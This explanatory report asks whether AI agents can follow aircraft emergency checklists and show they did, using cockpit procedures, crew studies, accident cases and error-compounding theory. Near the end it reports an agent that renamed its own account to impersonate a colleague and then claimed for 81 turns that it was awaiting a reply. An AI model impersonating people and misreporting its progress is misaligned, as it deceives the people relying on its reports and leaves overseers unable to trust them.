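# Whether AI Systems Can Follow Fixed Procedures, Such as Aircraft Emergency Checklists, and Show That They Did

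## What a fixed procedure is, and what it means to show that it was followed

A fixed procedure is a written set of steps that an organisation approves before the task arises. Whoever later does the task carries out the steps in the order and under the conditions that the text specifies. Laboratories, factories and offices call this a standard operating procedure (SOP). Pilots' emergency checklists are among the strictest examples, because a crew may have to work through one in smoke or with an engine stopped. Researchers now test whether procedures like these can be followed by learned systems, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by programmers. The claim at issue is that such a system can both carry out the procedure and prove afterwards that it did.

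### How an airline checklist is built

Airline crews keep their emergency checklists in a quick reference handbook (QRH), a booklet or electronic document for abnormal and emergency situations that often holds the checklists for normal flight too. The aircraft's manufacturer supplies procedures and the airline adapts them. *Designing Flightdeck Procedures*, a NASA report by Barshi, Mauro and colleagues (2016), explains that this is because manufacturers sell to customers all over the world, so their procedures seldom go beyond the engineering needs of the aircraft. The wording matters a good deal. In one case that the report describes as carefully evaluated, airline pilots made 84% fewer observed errors with procedures developed by its recommended method.

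The pilot flying controls the flight path, while the pilot monitoring watches the aircraft's systems, calls out deviations and handles tasks unrelated to steering. Under SunExpress' *QRH B737-800W*, a 2008 airline handbook for the Boeing 737-800, both pilots first do the urgent items from memory, each in their own area, at the direction of the pilot flying. The pilot flying calls for the printed checklist only when the flight path is under control, the aircraft is out of any critical phase such as takeoff or landing, and the memory items are complete. The pilot monitoring then reads aloud the title and enough of the opening lines to make sure the crew has the right page.

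Those opening lines include a condition statement, which describes what the crew should see if the checklist applies. In Boeing's *Quick Reference Handbook* (2006) for the 737, the condition for one checklist is that the PASS OXY ON light is lit, which means the passenger oxygen system has activated. Some checklists add an objective, the result the crew should expect.

NASA researchers who compared 737 handbooks define memory items as actions so urgent that the crew has no time to consult a printed list. They note that different handbooks call these memory, recall or immediate action items. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Design, Presentation and Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* (2006) advised designers to include at most six, and preferably four, because stress impairs recall. The Authority's website now marks the document as withdrawn and partly out of date.

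Most items on an emergency checklist are read-and-do, which means that one pilot reads the item and then one of the pilots does it. In normal flight, crews mostly use another method, which the flight-operations note *Checklists* calls challenge-and-response. They set the switches from memory, then read the list to check the critical ones.

Decision items split the list into branches. When a door light comes on in a 737, for example, the crew proceeds normally if cabin pressure is normal and turns to further steps if it is not. Branches can contain further branches. A NASA presentation describes a checklist for lost electrical power in which the crew has to choose among four conditions, the fourth of which has its own set of conditions. The crew then reviews consequences that also apply to two of the other conditions, and finally has to complete a different checklist.

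Notes explain a checklist item, while cautions and warnings alert the crew to its risks, so the UK Civil Aviation Authority wanted cautions printed above the action they concern. Crews leave deferred items for a later phase of flight. Boeing's text, as a pilot reposted it under the title *BOEING QRH ADVICE ON NON NORMAL CHECKLISTS*, describes these as the special items that configure the airplane for landing. A 737 crew that reaches them announces that the checklist is complete except for deferred items, so even "complete" has an exact meaning that a crew can get wrong. SunExpress also tells its pilots, in the same *QRH B737-800W*, that nobody can write a checklist for every conceivable situation.

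### An electrical fire in a Cessna 172S

Light aircraft have a simpler document, the pilot's operating handbook (POH), which contains the manufacturer's emergency procedures. Often one person flies the aircraft, reads the procedure and carries it out. The running example is the 14-step procedure for an electrical fire in flight from Cessna's 2007 handbook for the 172S, a single-engine aircraft.

| Step | Control | Setting | Condition |
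|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standby battery switch | Off | |
| 2 | Master switch (alternator and battery) | Off | |
| 3 | Cabin vents | Closed | |
| 4 | Cabin heat and cabin air knobs | Off | |
| 5 | Fire extinguisher | Activate | If there is one on board |
| 6 | Avionics switch, buses 1 and 2 | Off | |
| 7 | All other switches | Off | Except the magnetos |
| 8 | Cabin vents | Open | When sure that the fire is completely out |
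| 9 | Cabin heat and cabin air knobs | On | When sure that the fire is completely out |
| 10 | Circuit breakers | Look for open ones, do not reset | Steps 10 to 14 only if the fire is out and the flight to the nearest suitable landing place needs electrical power |
| 11 | Master switch (alternator and battery) | On | As for step 10 |
| 12 | Standby battery switch | Armed | As for step 10 |
| 13 | Avionics switch, bus 1 | On | As for step 10 |
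| 14 | Avionics switch, bus 2 | On | As for step 10 |

The first seven steps cut the electricity and the draughts. The magnetos stay on because they make the engine's sparks without using the aircraft's electrical system. The standby battery comes first on the list. Cessna explains elsewhere in the handbook that this battery automatically feeds the essential circuits for at least half an hour when the main supply falls below 20 volts, so a pilot who turned off only the master switch could leave current running to the burning wire.

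The first seven steps have no branches. From step 8, the procedure depends on whether the fire is out, which the pilot can't tell from switch positions. Cessna warns the pilot to make sure that it is out before using outside air to clear the smoke, but the handbook lists no instrument for checking this. Recognizing the emergency also depends on the pilot's senses, since the usual first sign is the smell of burning insulation.

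In the last five steps, the pilot must also judge whether to restore power. Restoring it can re-ignite the fire, and the pilot may not notice at once, according to Boldmethod, a flight-training website. A pilot in cloud may need the instruments and can be right to restore power, while a pilot in clear daylight near an airport can be right to land with it off. The correct action for an open circuit breaker depends on which procedure applies. In this checklist the pilot must leave it alone, because it may mark the source of the fire. When the airspeed display fails, Cessna tells the same pilot to reset the relevant open breaker once. SunExpress lets a captain reset a tripped breaker once in flight, after about two minutes of cooling, if losing the circuit has a significant adverse effect on safety.

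### Procedure, trace and conformance

Formally, a procedure has an entry condition *E* and a set of steps. Each step *i* has an action *aᵢ* (a control and the setting it should take), a guard *gᵢ* that is true if this run needs the step, and a precondition *pᵢ* that must be true when the action is taken. The relation *i* ≺ *j* means that step *i* must come before step *j*, and *F* is the set of forbidden acts. For step 11 of the Cessna list, the action is to turn the master switch on, the guard is that the rest of the flight needs electrical power, and the precondition is that the fire is out. Resetting an open breaker belongs to *F*.

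The checklist's numbering can be read in more than one way. If it is read strictly, only one sequence is acceptable. If order matters only between blocks, so that steps 1 to 7 come before steps 8 and 9, and these come before steps 10 to 14, then 7! × 2! × 5! = 1,209,600 sequences are acceptable. Cessna's introduction to the emergency section does not settle which reading applies, so anyone scoring a run has to choose one.

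A trace is the ordered record of one run: every action, its arguments, the readings taken and the results returned. It has the form

τ = (*o*₀, *a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, *o*₂, …, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

where each *a* is now an action as it happened and each *o* is whatever reading or result came back. The trace has conformance if *E* held at the start, every step whose guard was true appears with the right setting, the steps stand in an order that ≺ permits, each precondition held when its step took place, and nothing from *F* appears anywhere.

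The final position of the switches cannot replace the trace. A pilot who completes all 14 steps ends with the master switch on, the standby battery armed, both avionics buses on and the vents open. These settings are close to those of an ordinary cruise, so someone looking at a photograph of the controls could hardly tell that pilot from one who had touched nothing.

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar definitions in a simulated cockpit where AI models operate the switches. Its procedures include the one for the Cessna electrical fire. The software divides the state of the aircraft into indicators that the model can read, controls that it can set, and hidden facts, such as whether an engine is on fire, that change only when the required conditions are met. A run passes if every goal is met at the end and no safety rule was broken at any point. A model that breaks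 a rule with a dangerous setting fails the run even if it corrects the setting later. The benchmark enforces the order of steps only where a step depends on an earlier one or a safety rule requires it.

The simulator's programmers know whether the fire is out. A trace from a real cockpit contains only readings, so it can show that the pilot waited and looked before opening the vents, but it cannot establish that the fire was out, as the procedure requires, unless a sensor recorded the fire itself.

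### Ways a run can fail

Human crews make all the mistakes in the table below, and so can software. Each one requires something different from the record.

| Failure | Example in the electrical fire | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The pilot never turns off the standby battery | Starting positions and every later switch movement |
| Wrong order | The pilot restores the master switch before looking at the circuit breakers | The sequence of actions |
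| Wrong setting | The pilot turns off only the alternator half of the master switch | The setting chosen, as well as the control touched |
| Condition wrongly judged | The pilot restores power while insulation still smoulders | An independent reading of the fire |
| Wrong checklist | The pilot follows the engine fire list | The symptoms present before the first step |
| Completion falsely claimed | The pilot reports closed vents without having closed them | A log that the person or system reporting did not write |

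Choosing the wrong checklist can do more harm than any single mistake in following the right one. Cessna's engine fire procedure begins by cutting off the fuel mixture and ends in a forced landing, so a pilot who uses it for an electrical fire shuts down a healthy engine. Choosing the cabin fire procedure by mistake is harder to detect, because its first five steps are identical to those for an electrical fire and a trace that stopped at step 5 would fit both.

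### Three separate claims

People who say a system followed a checklist may mean that it carried out the steps correctly, that the record of the run is true, or that others can rely on the system next time. Any one of these can be true when the other two are false.

Following a procedure correctly, having an accurate record of it, and having good grounds to rely on whoever carries it out are separate things. A pilot might handle her first electrical fire perfectly but, writing it up from memory that evening, report that she used the extinguisher after the avionics switch when she had used it before. She followed the procedure, but her record is false, and one success gives little reason to predict another. In another aircraft, a recorder might capture every switch movement while the pilot leaves the standby battery armed. That record is accurate, and it shows that he did not follow the procedure.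 An airline might reasonably depend on a system that completed the procedure in 9,990 of 10,000 realistic trials, but today's run could still fail, and without a recorder nobody would find out.

The claims therefore need different evidence. Showing that the procedure was executed correctly means comparing what happened with what the procedure required. Showing that the record is true requires a recorder that does not depend on the honesty or memory of whoever acted. Showing that the system can be relied on requires many runs under conditions like those it will face. Even if a hundred independent runs under the same conditions all succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

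### Learned systems and why their difficulty is in dispute

A programmer could write the switch settings in the Cessna list as a short program. An inspector could then find the line that turns off the standby battery, and the computer would execute that line whenever its condition was true. A large language model, the main kind of learned system in the studies that follow, contains no such line. Training on huge amounts of text adjusts its numerical parameters, and any tendency to turn off the standby battery comes from all of them together. The model usually picks each piece of its output at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so the same request can lead to different actions when it is repeated. An agent is a language model that acts through tools. It issues a command, reads the result and selects its next action. In the cockpit of Yuan and colleagues, one command reads an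 instrument, another sets a control, and a third ends the run.

In one of the electrical fire runs by Yuan and colleagues, an agent built on the model deepseek-v4-pro turned off the master switch, closed the vents and used the extinguisher, but skipped the standby battery, reasoning that it should probably stay armed for normal operation. The simulated fire kept burning. Five readings in a row showed the fire warning, but the agent reasoned that the light might stay on until a reset. It then opened the vents, restored power and ended the run. The log is complete and accurate, but the run it records did not conform to the procedure. The researchers had withheld the handbook's emergency text and told the models to recall the procedure, so the run tested whether the model remembered the steps as well as whether it carried them out.

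There are sensible reasons to expect fixed procedures to be easy for AI. Experts did the hard thinking when they wrote the list. The text is short, the settings are discrete, and a program can check many of the steps. A model can keep a whole handbook in its context and does not tire. If it can solve open-ended problems, it should find it easier to read a line and set a switch.

Doubters answer that checklists are often less forgiving than open-ended problems. An essay can still be good with a clumsy sentence in it, but a fire can keep burning after 13 of 14 steps are done correctly. Doubters also see a danger in how much a model knows, because a reasonable belief can be wrong for a particular checklist. It is reasonable to believe that a standby battery is "armed for normal operation", but that was wrong on that page, and the advice to reset a breaker is right in one Cessna checklist and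 wrong in another. Somebody also still has to judge the conditions.

Doubters may also ask why anyone would use a learned system, since ordinary code runs a completely fixed procedure more predictably, and a procedure that needs judgement is no longer the easy case. The best reply is that most procedures exist only as prose written for people. A language model can follow a new one without a programmer first translating it into code, and it can try to judge "if" conditions that hand-written software has no sensor to check. This reply holds only if the model follows the prose exactly every time, which has to be measured.

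## How well human crews and conventional automation follow checklists

Trained airline crews do not always follow their checklists exactly either. The baselines for a learned system to beat are therefore what pilots do on real flights and what hand-written cockpit software already does for them.

### What an observer recorded on 60 flights

In their NASA study *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) tried to record every departure from written procedure that airline crews made, however small. Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 ordinary flights at three airlines from the spare cockpit seat. He studied each airline's manual beforehand, took notes by hand during the flight and wrote them up afterwards. The researchers called the departures "deviations" rather than "errors" because a pilot sometimes has a good reason to depart from the manual.

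The observer recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight. Of these, 194 involved checklists, 391 involved monitoring, and the remaining 314 involved the basic work of flying, navigating, planning and setting up systems. Every flight had at least one deviation, though about a third had no checklist deviations.

| What the pilot did with the checklist | Times |
|---|---|
| Set the switches from the list, instead of setting them first and checking them afterwards | 48 |
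| Answered without looking, answered before looking, or called a wrongly set item correct | 43 |
| Left an item out, or gave an incomplete or wrongly worded answer | 42 |
| Started the checklist at a bad moment | 31 |
| Recited it from memory | 17 |
| Failed to call for it | 13 |

The most common deviation is to go straight to the printed checklist for normal flight. Pilots who do this miss steps because the list covers only the critical items. At one airline, they skipped a scan of the flight instruments for failure flags.

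The 43 unreliable answers matter more to anyone who wants proof that a procedure was carried out. One captain answered "On" to an item about an air supply that was off. A voice recorder would have captured the expected answer at the right moment, but that answer was false.

Crews corrected only 18% of all deviations, and 14% of those involving checklists. They caught 10 of the 13 times a pilot failed to call for a checklist, but only one of the 48 times a pilot used one incorrectly. Captains monitoring a flying first officer corrected 27.9% of the first officer's deviations, while first officers monitoring a flying captain corrected 12.1% of the captain's. Berman could not tell whether the first officers noticed fewer deviations or were less willing to speak up.

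Converting these counts to error rates requires a denominator. One of the airlines had ten checklists, with 197 challenges and responses in total. Dividing the average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight by 197 gives about 1.6% per item. Dismukes and Berman estimate that the rate is "probably well under one percent", because they allow for several ways to go wrong at each item, such as failing to look or using non-standard words. Comparisons between pilots and software have to use the same denominator for both.

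Crews also broke a rule that leaves little room for interpretation. The airlines required them to abandon a landing if the aircraft was still outside set limits, such as those for speed and thrust, at a fixed height of 1,000 or 500 feet. Nine flights were outside the limits at that height. One crew climbed away as required, and the other eight landed. All eight brought the aircraft within limits before touchdown, but one did so only at 200 feet and landed long.

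Most deviations had no visible effect. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of the 518 deviations did nothing worse than weaken a safeguard, while 44 put the aircraft in a state that the crew had to correct. But several safeguards can fail together. In 2005, the crew of a Helios Airways 737 failed to notice during preflight that a pressurisation switch was set to manual, then missed it again in two checklists. The pilots lost consciousness as the aircraft climbed, and all 121 people aboard died.

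Each flight had only one observer, so nobody could check how consistently he recorded what he saw. He used the direction of pilots' heads to judge whether they had looked at an item. An earlier study of 314 flights counted only 1.84 errors per flight, probably because its observers did not record such minor events. The 60 flights were also routine, so the figures measure how crews use normal checklists they have long practised, when they have time to spare.

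### US Airways 1549: no time to finish

In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit Canada geese soon after takeoff from New York's LaGuardia airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The crew landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and everyone on board survived. The NTSB (2025), the US agency that investigates aviation accidents, reconstructed how the crew used the checklist.

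The captain took control about 12 seconds after the impact. Five seconds later, he called for the three-page Engine Dual Failure checklist. Airbus had designed it for failures above 20,000 feet, because its aircraft fly mostly at high altitude, and had not considered writing one for low altitude. According to *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, the pilots completed nine of the fifteen steps in Part 1 and none in Parts 2 and 3. They stopped before reaching the instructions for landing on water, which they needed most.

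The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight the engines, as the checklist instructed, but no pilot could have restarted them. In FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025), the investigators conclude that the crew would not have spent that time if the engines' control system had been able to report the damage. The handbook was also inconsistent about switching off ground-proximity warnings. This step was in the separate Ditching checklist but missing from the ditching part of the Engine Dual Failure checklist, so whether a crew following the handbook exactly would have done it depended on which checklist they used.

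Right after the bird strike, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. This kept the aircraft's electrical power on and preserved the flight computers' protection against a stall. The crew never reached the checklist item for starting the unit, and the NTSB concluded that they would not have completed this critical step if they had followed the printed order.

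The crew did not follow the checklist exactly. They skipped most of the steps and started the auxiliary power unit much earlier than the checklist specified. Investigators nevertheless endorsed both the early start and the choice of checklist. The checklist had been approved for a different situation, and a system that followed it exactly would have kept trying to restart the dead engines until the aircraft reached the water.

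The accident also shows why investigators do not rely on memory. The captain said he had reached the recommended gliding speed at once and held it until he prepared the aircraft for landing, but the flight data recorder showed the aircraft below that speed for most of the descent. In the last 200 feet, it was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that gives a proper margin above the stall. The captain had no apparent reason to mislead anyone. His attention had narrowed, as he said himself, and the ground-proximity warnings had suppressed the low-speed warning.

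Crews handle emergencies far better when they have a checklist that fits. The NTSB cites a NASA review of voluntary safety reports in which crews handled over 86% of "textbook" emergencies (those with a good checklist) well, but only about 7% of the others. Pilots choose what to report, so neither figure is a rate for all flights. Even so, the large gap suggests that much of what looks like human skill at emergencies depends on someone having written the right procedure beforehand.

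Investigators heard about one remedy called a gate, which is a checklist instruction to skip to a later step if the aircraft is below, for example, 3,000 feet. Aircraft already measure their altitude, so ordinary software could apply a gate like this without machine learning, but someone would first have to foresee the need for it.

### Qantas 32: more prompts than one crew could absorb quickly

In November 2010, an engine on Qantas 32, an Airbus A380, burst during the climb out of Singapore, and the debris damaged the aircraft's structure and systems. The crew had time, but they also had a great deal to do. The electronic centralised aircraft monitor (ECAM), which displays alerts and their procedures, showed messages about hydraulics, electrical power, flight controls, brakes, fuel and the centre of gravity, according to Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's "professional"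 response*. *Quantifying automatable checklist items on a commercial flightdeck* (Reitsma, van Paassen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the five pilots in the cockpit needed more than 50 minutes to complete the initial procedures.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau states in its official summary, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), that the crew returned safely after "completing the required actions for the multitude of system failures". The Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, quotes the bureau's final report as commending them for following standard operating procedures. Popular retellings often emphasise instead that the pilots rightly refused some of the computer's prompts, such as those to transfer fuel through a damaged system.

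Both descriptions can be true, because refusing an unsafe prompt may be part of good procedure. But what the investigators wrote does not support the claim that the crew saved the aircraft by ignoring the checklist. Starting the auxiliary power unit on US Airways 1549 is a better example of a useful, well-documented departure from the written order. On Qantas 32, each ECAM message concerned one system, so the crew still had to judge what the remaining systems could do together.

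### How an electronic checklist keeps its place

Boeing built its electronic checklist for the 777 to prevent the errors that crews make with paper checklists. *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) describes the version in service, and *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist* (Linskens, 2020) describes the colours and controls on the later 787.

1. The aircraft detects a fault, displays an alert and puts the matching checklist in a queue. If related failures call for conflicting actions, the software collects the correct steps in one checklist and holds back the others.
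2. A pilot opens the checklist, and a box marks the first incomplete item.
3. If the item has a sensor, the software reads the position of the switch and turns the line green when it is right. A pilot who moves the wrong switch sees that the line has not changed.
4. If the item has no sensor, a pilot does it and then clicks a grey box beside it.
5. At a branch, the software chooses the path if it has the necessary reading. If not, it waits for a pilot to select yes or no. It then colours the steps on the unused path blue and moves past them.
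6. The software attaches deferred items to the approach or landing checklist, where the crew will meet them at the right time. It also collects any operational notes, which the crew must review before completing the approach checklist.
7. "Checklist complete" appears only when no item is still open.

The checklist software tracks the crew's place, keeps them on the applicable branch and records the status of each item. Pilots can still override an item, although airlines generally advise against it. The strength of the evidence that a completed item was actually done depends on the type of item.

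| Item | What completes the line | What that establishes | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch with a sensor | The sensor reads the required position | The switch is where it should be | That the pump or valve behind it responded, unless another sensor reads that |
| Action without a sensor | A pilot clicks the box | Somebody clicked | That anybody did the action |
| Branch with a sensor | The software reads a light or a measurement | What the sensor reported | That the sensor was right |
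| Branch without a sensor | A pilot selects yes or no | The pilot's answer | That the answer was true |
| Timer | The countdown ends | The time has passed | That the wait had the intended effect |

If a Cessna 172S had such a display, its software could confirm that the standby battery switch was off, but the pilot would still have to click a box to confirm that the electrical fire was completely out. That click would be no stronger as evidence than the captain's spoken "On" in Berman's notes.

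Boeing shows the alert on one display and the checklist on another, where completed lines stay visible in green. Airbus's ECAM shows the procedure as part of the alerting system. *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks* (Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021) likens ECAM to designs that show only the current step. Pilots are less likely to lose their place when they see one step at a time, but a full list lets a second pilot see at a glance what is done and what comes next. Crews still need the handbook with either arrangement. The crew of US Airways 1549, for example, used the printed checklist even though they were flying an Airbus.

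### How many accidents the software might have prevented

Two Boeing employees went through several hundred airliner accidents from late 1978 to 2001 and studied 81 of them closely. For each, they estimated *P*ₑ, the probability that the crew had made a checklist error. They then estimated *P*ᵥ, the probability that a particular kind of electronic checklist would have prevented the accident, given that error. The probability of a "save" is

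*P*ₛ = *P*ₑ × *P*ᵥ

and the sum over all the accidents is the expected number prevented. Boorman gives 8.3 for a checklist with no sensed items and no link to the aircraft's alerts, and 15.2 for the 777's integrated version. The figure rises to 19.5 for a possible later design that would also warn a crew about to take off or land with a checklist unfinished. Most of the benefit over the simplest version thus comes from connecting the list to the aircraft.

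The estimates rest on the judgement of two people who, as Boorman acknowledges, "were not unbiased", and nobody has tested them by experiment. Some of the individual cases are still persuasive. In Detroit in 1987, a crew distracted while taxiing skipped the checklist that contained the flap setting and went on to the next one. The aircraft crashed on takeoff, killing 156 people. The 777's software always displays the next checklist in sequence, so it would have shown the crew the one they had missed, with the flap item still marked incomplete.

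Conventional automation also failed in the Detroit accident. The aircraft had a system that should have alerted the crew to the flaps, but it did not work, and investigators never determined why. The 777's electronic checklist does not prevent every human error either. If a crew omits all the checklists for a phase of flight, it gets no warning until somebody next opens the display.

### Letting the software move the switches

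Once an aircraft can sense whether a switch is in the right position, letting software move the switch is a small further step. Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues at Delft University of Technology built a checklist display that does both, partly so that airliners could fly with fewer pilots, which regulators would have to accept. The pilot presses a button to start the automation and can stop it at any time. The software sets the items that the aircraft can sense, allowing half a second for each switch, while a bar shows its progress. It also runs the timers and calculates landing distances.

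The designers left items without sensors to the pilots, along with some items that have sensors. The software does not operate a switch that both pilots must agree on, a guarded switch, or a switch whose effect the crew cannot reverse in flight. The shortened checklist omits the items the software handles, but a pilot can still open the full version.

Fourteen airline pilots tried the system in a simulator with touchscreens, and the researchers analysed the results of twelve. Six of the twelve used the automated checklist, and the other six used a copy of the Boeing 787's checklist. Each pilot dealt with an electrical failure and a hydraulic leak while answering radio calls, but none had to fly the aircraft.

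| Median result | Ordinary electronic checklist | Automated checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on checklists, electrical failure | 729 seconds | 501 seconds |
| Time spent on checklists, hydraulic leak | 322 seconds | 187 seconds |
| Total time to finish, electrical failure | 833 seconds | 602 seconds |
| Total time to finish, hydraulic leak | 349 seconds | 240 seconds |
| Time to choose an airport, electrical failure | 475 seconds | 233 seconds |
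| Time to choose an airport, hydraulic leak | 329 seconds | 158 seconds |

Linskens and colleagues report that time spent on checklists fell by 31.3% and 42.0% with the automated checklist, and that both reductions were statistically significant. The fall in total time, which includes thinking about the failure and planning the rest of the flight, was not significant. The published p-values for checklist time, 0.033 and 0.046, match a one-sided test, which looks only for a reduction. A two-sided test on the same rankings gives about 0.065 and 0.093, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The pilots with the automated checklist were also younger and less experienced, averaging 35 years of age and 6,800 flying hours, against 44 years and 10,150 hours in the other group.

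The researchers expected automation to reduce workload but found no significant difference. They also found no significant difference in the pilots' awareness of the situation, though a test with six people in each group could easily miss one. Median awareness scores were lower with automation in both scenarios. All the pilots who used the automated display asked for more feedback on what it had done, which suggests that the gain in speed came with some loss of awareness of the aircraft's state.

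The researchers chose not to measure accuracy, because both displays mark a checklist complete only when every step is correct, and because pilots may override a step on purpose. That choice is reasonable for a comparison of speed, but it means the result is not evidence that automation makes fewer mistakes.

One mistake the pilots did make involved something the checklist did not mention. After the electrical failure, the instructions were to land at the nearest suitable airport. The nearest one allowed only a satellite-type approach, which some of the pilots' airlines prohibit with that failure. None of the twelve considered whether the approach was still permitted, and finishing the checklist faster did not prevent the mistake.

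### Emergency autoland

Some small aircraft already have conventional software that performs an entire emergency procedure without a pilot. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020 on the Piper M600, takes over when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically. It selects an airport based on factors such as weather, fuel and runway length, announces the planned landing by radio, then lands and stops the aircraft.

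Autoland's first known use in a real emergency came in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air landed itself near Denver after losing cabin pressure. The aircraft's operator said the two pilots were conscious and chose to leave the system in control. The flight shows that the procedure can work outside a test, but it is almost no evidence of reliability, because one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 95%. Trust in Autoland therefore has to rest on the engineering and testing behind it.

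Autoland also has a narrower task than its name might suggest. Its designers made it respond to a long list of possible emergencies in one way, by landing as soon as practicable, and gave the software the measurements it needs to do so. It does not have to determine why a cabin smells of smoke or whether to restore a circuit.

### The work that remains for a learned system

Reitsma and colleagues sorted all 1,626 items in the 159 checklists of an ordinary handbook, the Boeing 737-800's, by whether the same kind of software could take them over. They rated 39% as suitable for automation, including timers and instructions to go to another checklist. Another 34% only give the crew information, and the remaining 27% stay manual. The researchers made these ratings themselves, and did not build the system or estimate how much time it would save.

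The share of items left manual overstates how much ordinary software can't do. Reitsma and colleagues kept thrust, flaps, landing gear and other settings that affect how the aircraft flies manual so that pilots would stay ready to take over. A computer could move many of those controls. Other items do need a person, such as closing a door or looking out of a window at the wing, and a language model without a camera or an arm can't do them either.

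The researchers rated 175 of the 209 decision items, where a checklist branches, as automatable, because most of them depend only on whether a light is on or a reading has passed a limit. They did not rate the other 34 as automatable. This is the more surprising part of the count, since branches seem to call for judgment. On a modern airliner, a learned system that only reads a line, checks a light and sets a switch therefore does what software already does by rules that people can inspect, and a sensor can supply the record in either case.

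The case for using a language model has to rest on tasks that rules and sensors don't cover. One is choosing a procedure when there is no alert, or when there are dozens. Another is noticing that a checklist written for 20,000 feet does not suit an aircraft close to the ground, or that the airport it specifies may be unusable. A third is handling conditions that no sensor detects, though the model's advantage here is smaller than it looks. If a pilot says in plain words that the cabin smells of burning insulation, the model may find the right page, but it cannot smell whether the fire is out.

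## Theory and laboratory tests of long sequences of simple steps

A model that gets almost every step right can still fail most long procedures, because one mistake is enough to spoil a run. Researchers have studied this with sums and puzzles, where a program can check every step and nobody has to make judgments such as whether a fire is out.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose that a model performs each step correctly with probability *p*, and that no step affects the chance of success at any other. It gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, three with *p* × *p* × *p*, and *n* steps with

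P(success) = *p*ⁿ

A model that is 99% reliable on single steps would complete the 14 steps of Cessna's electrical fire procedure only 87% of the time. Someone who tested it only on single steps might miss this and think it ready for use.

| Reliability of each step | 14 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49% | 36% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 87% | 82% | 37% | under 0.01% |
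| 99.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 90% |

For a 20-step procedure to succeed in 99.9% of runs, each step must succeed with probability 0.999^(1/20), or about 0.99995. That allows about one mistake in 20,000 steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a run can be if it is to succeed with probability *s*:

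*n* ≈ ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete a 69-step procedure about half the time. At 99.9%, it can complete 693 steps at the same success rate. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, lets the model complete a procedure about ten times as long.

The formula also shows why models can do a task some of the time well before they can do it reliably. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates models by the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It also publishes a figure for 80% success. If errors followed the formula, a model's 80% length would be about a third of its 50% length, and its 99.9% length about a 700th. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's 2025 estimate that the 50% length was doubling every seven months. At that pace,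 models would reach a given length at 80% reliability about 11 months after reaching it at 50%, and at 99.9% about five and a half years after. Faster progress would shorten both delays in proportion. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the actual gaps may differ, but a model's 50% length is a poor guide to what it can do dependably.

### When errors are not independent

Real errors tend to cluster, and their effect on a procedure depends on how they cluster. All three models in the next table get 99% of their steps right on average over runs of 100 steps.

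| Where the errors fall | Runs with no error |
|---|---|
| Evenly, over all steps of all runs | 37% |
| In half of the runs, at a rate of 2% per step | 57% |
| At one particular step, in every run | 0% |

The formula is too pessimistic when a few bad runs contain most of the errors. This could happen if a model sometimes misreads the checklist's title and so gets many steps wrong, while its other runs are clean. The formula is too optimistic when the errors all fall on one difficult step, or when a model becomes less accurate as the run goes on. The average accuracy that most tests report can't distinguish between these cases.

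A model may also detect a mistake and undo it. If a model that gets 99% of steps right catches nine in ten of its mistakes before they do harm, its effective success rate per step rises to 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Some mistakes can't be fully undone. A pilot who restores power to a smouldering wire can turn it off again, but the fire may already have restarted.

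In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for such corrections in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The first fault came at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31% of the runs something flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. Returning to a saved state would often not have helped, because in 56 runs the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

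Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

The sample contained only failed runs, so these findings show how errors persist but not how often agents recover from them. A language model annotated the runs, and the tasks were mostly open questions for which the agents had to make their own plans.

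### What a network can compute and what training finds

Following a checklist requires very little computation. Software can track one with a finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the latest input. For the Cessna list, the state could consist of the current step and whether the fire is out.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) examines how transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, simulate automata. An automaton handles its inputs one after another, while a transformer processes them all together, layer by layer. The paper proves that a transformer with few layers can still reproduce the result of a long sequence of steps, and that in some cases the number of layers needed does not grow with the length of the sequence. In the paper's experiments, transformers learned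 these shortcuts through ordinary training.

Suppose a light starts off and each press of a switch turns it on or off. To find out whether it is on after 100 presses, one can track it press by press or check whether the total number of presses is odd. Both methods are correct. But a network learns only from examples in training, and many rules that agree on every sequence of up to 100 presses give different answers at 1,000. Training therefore may not have produced a network that follows a procedure perfectly, even if such a network could exist.

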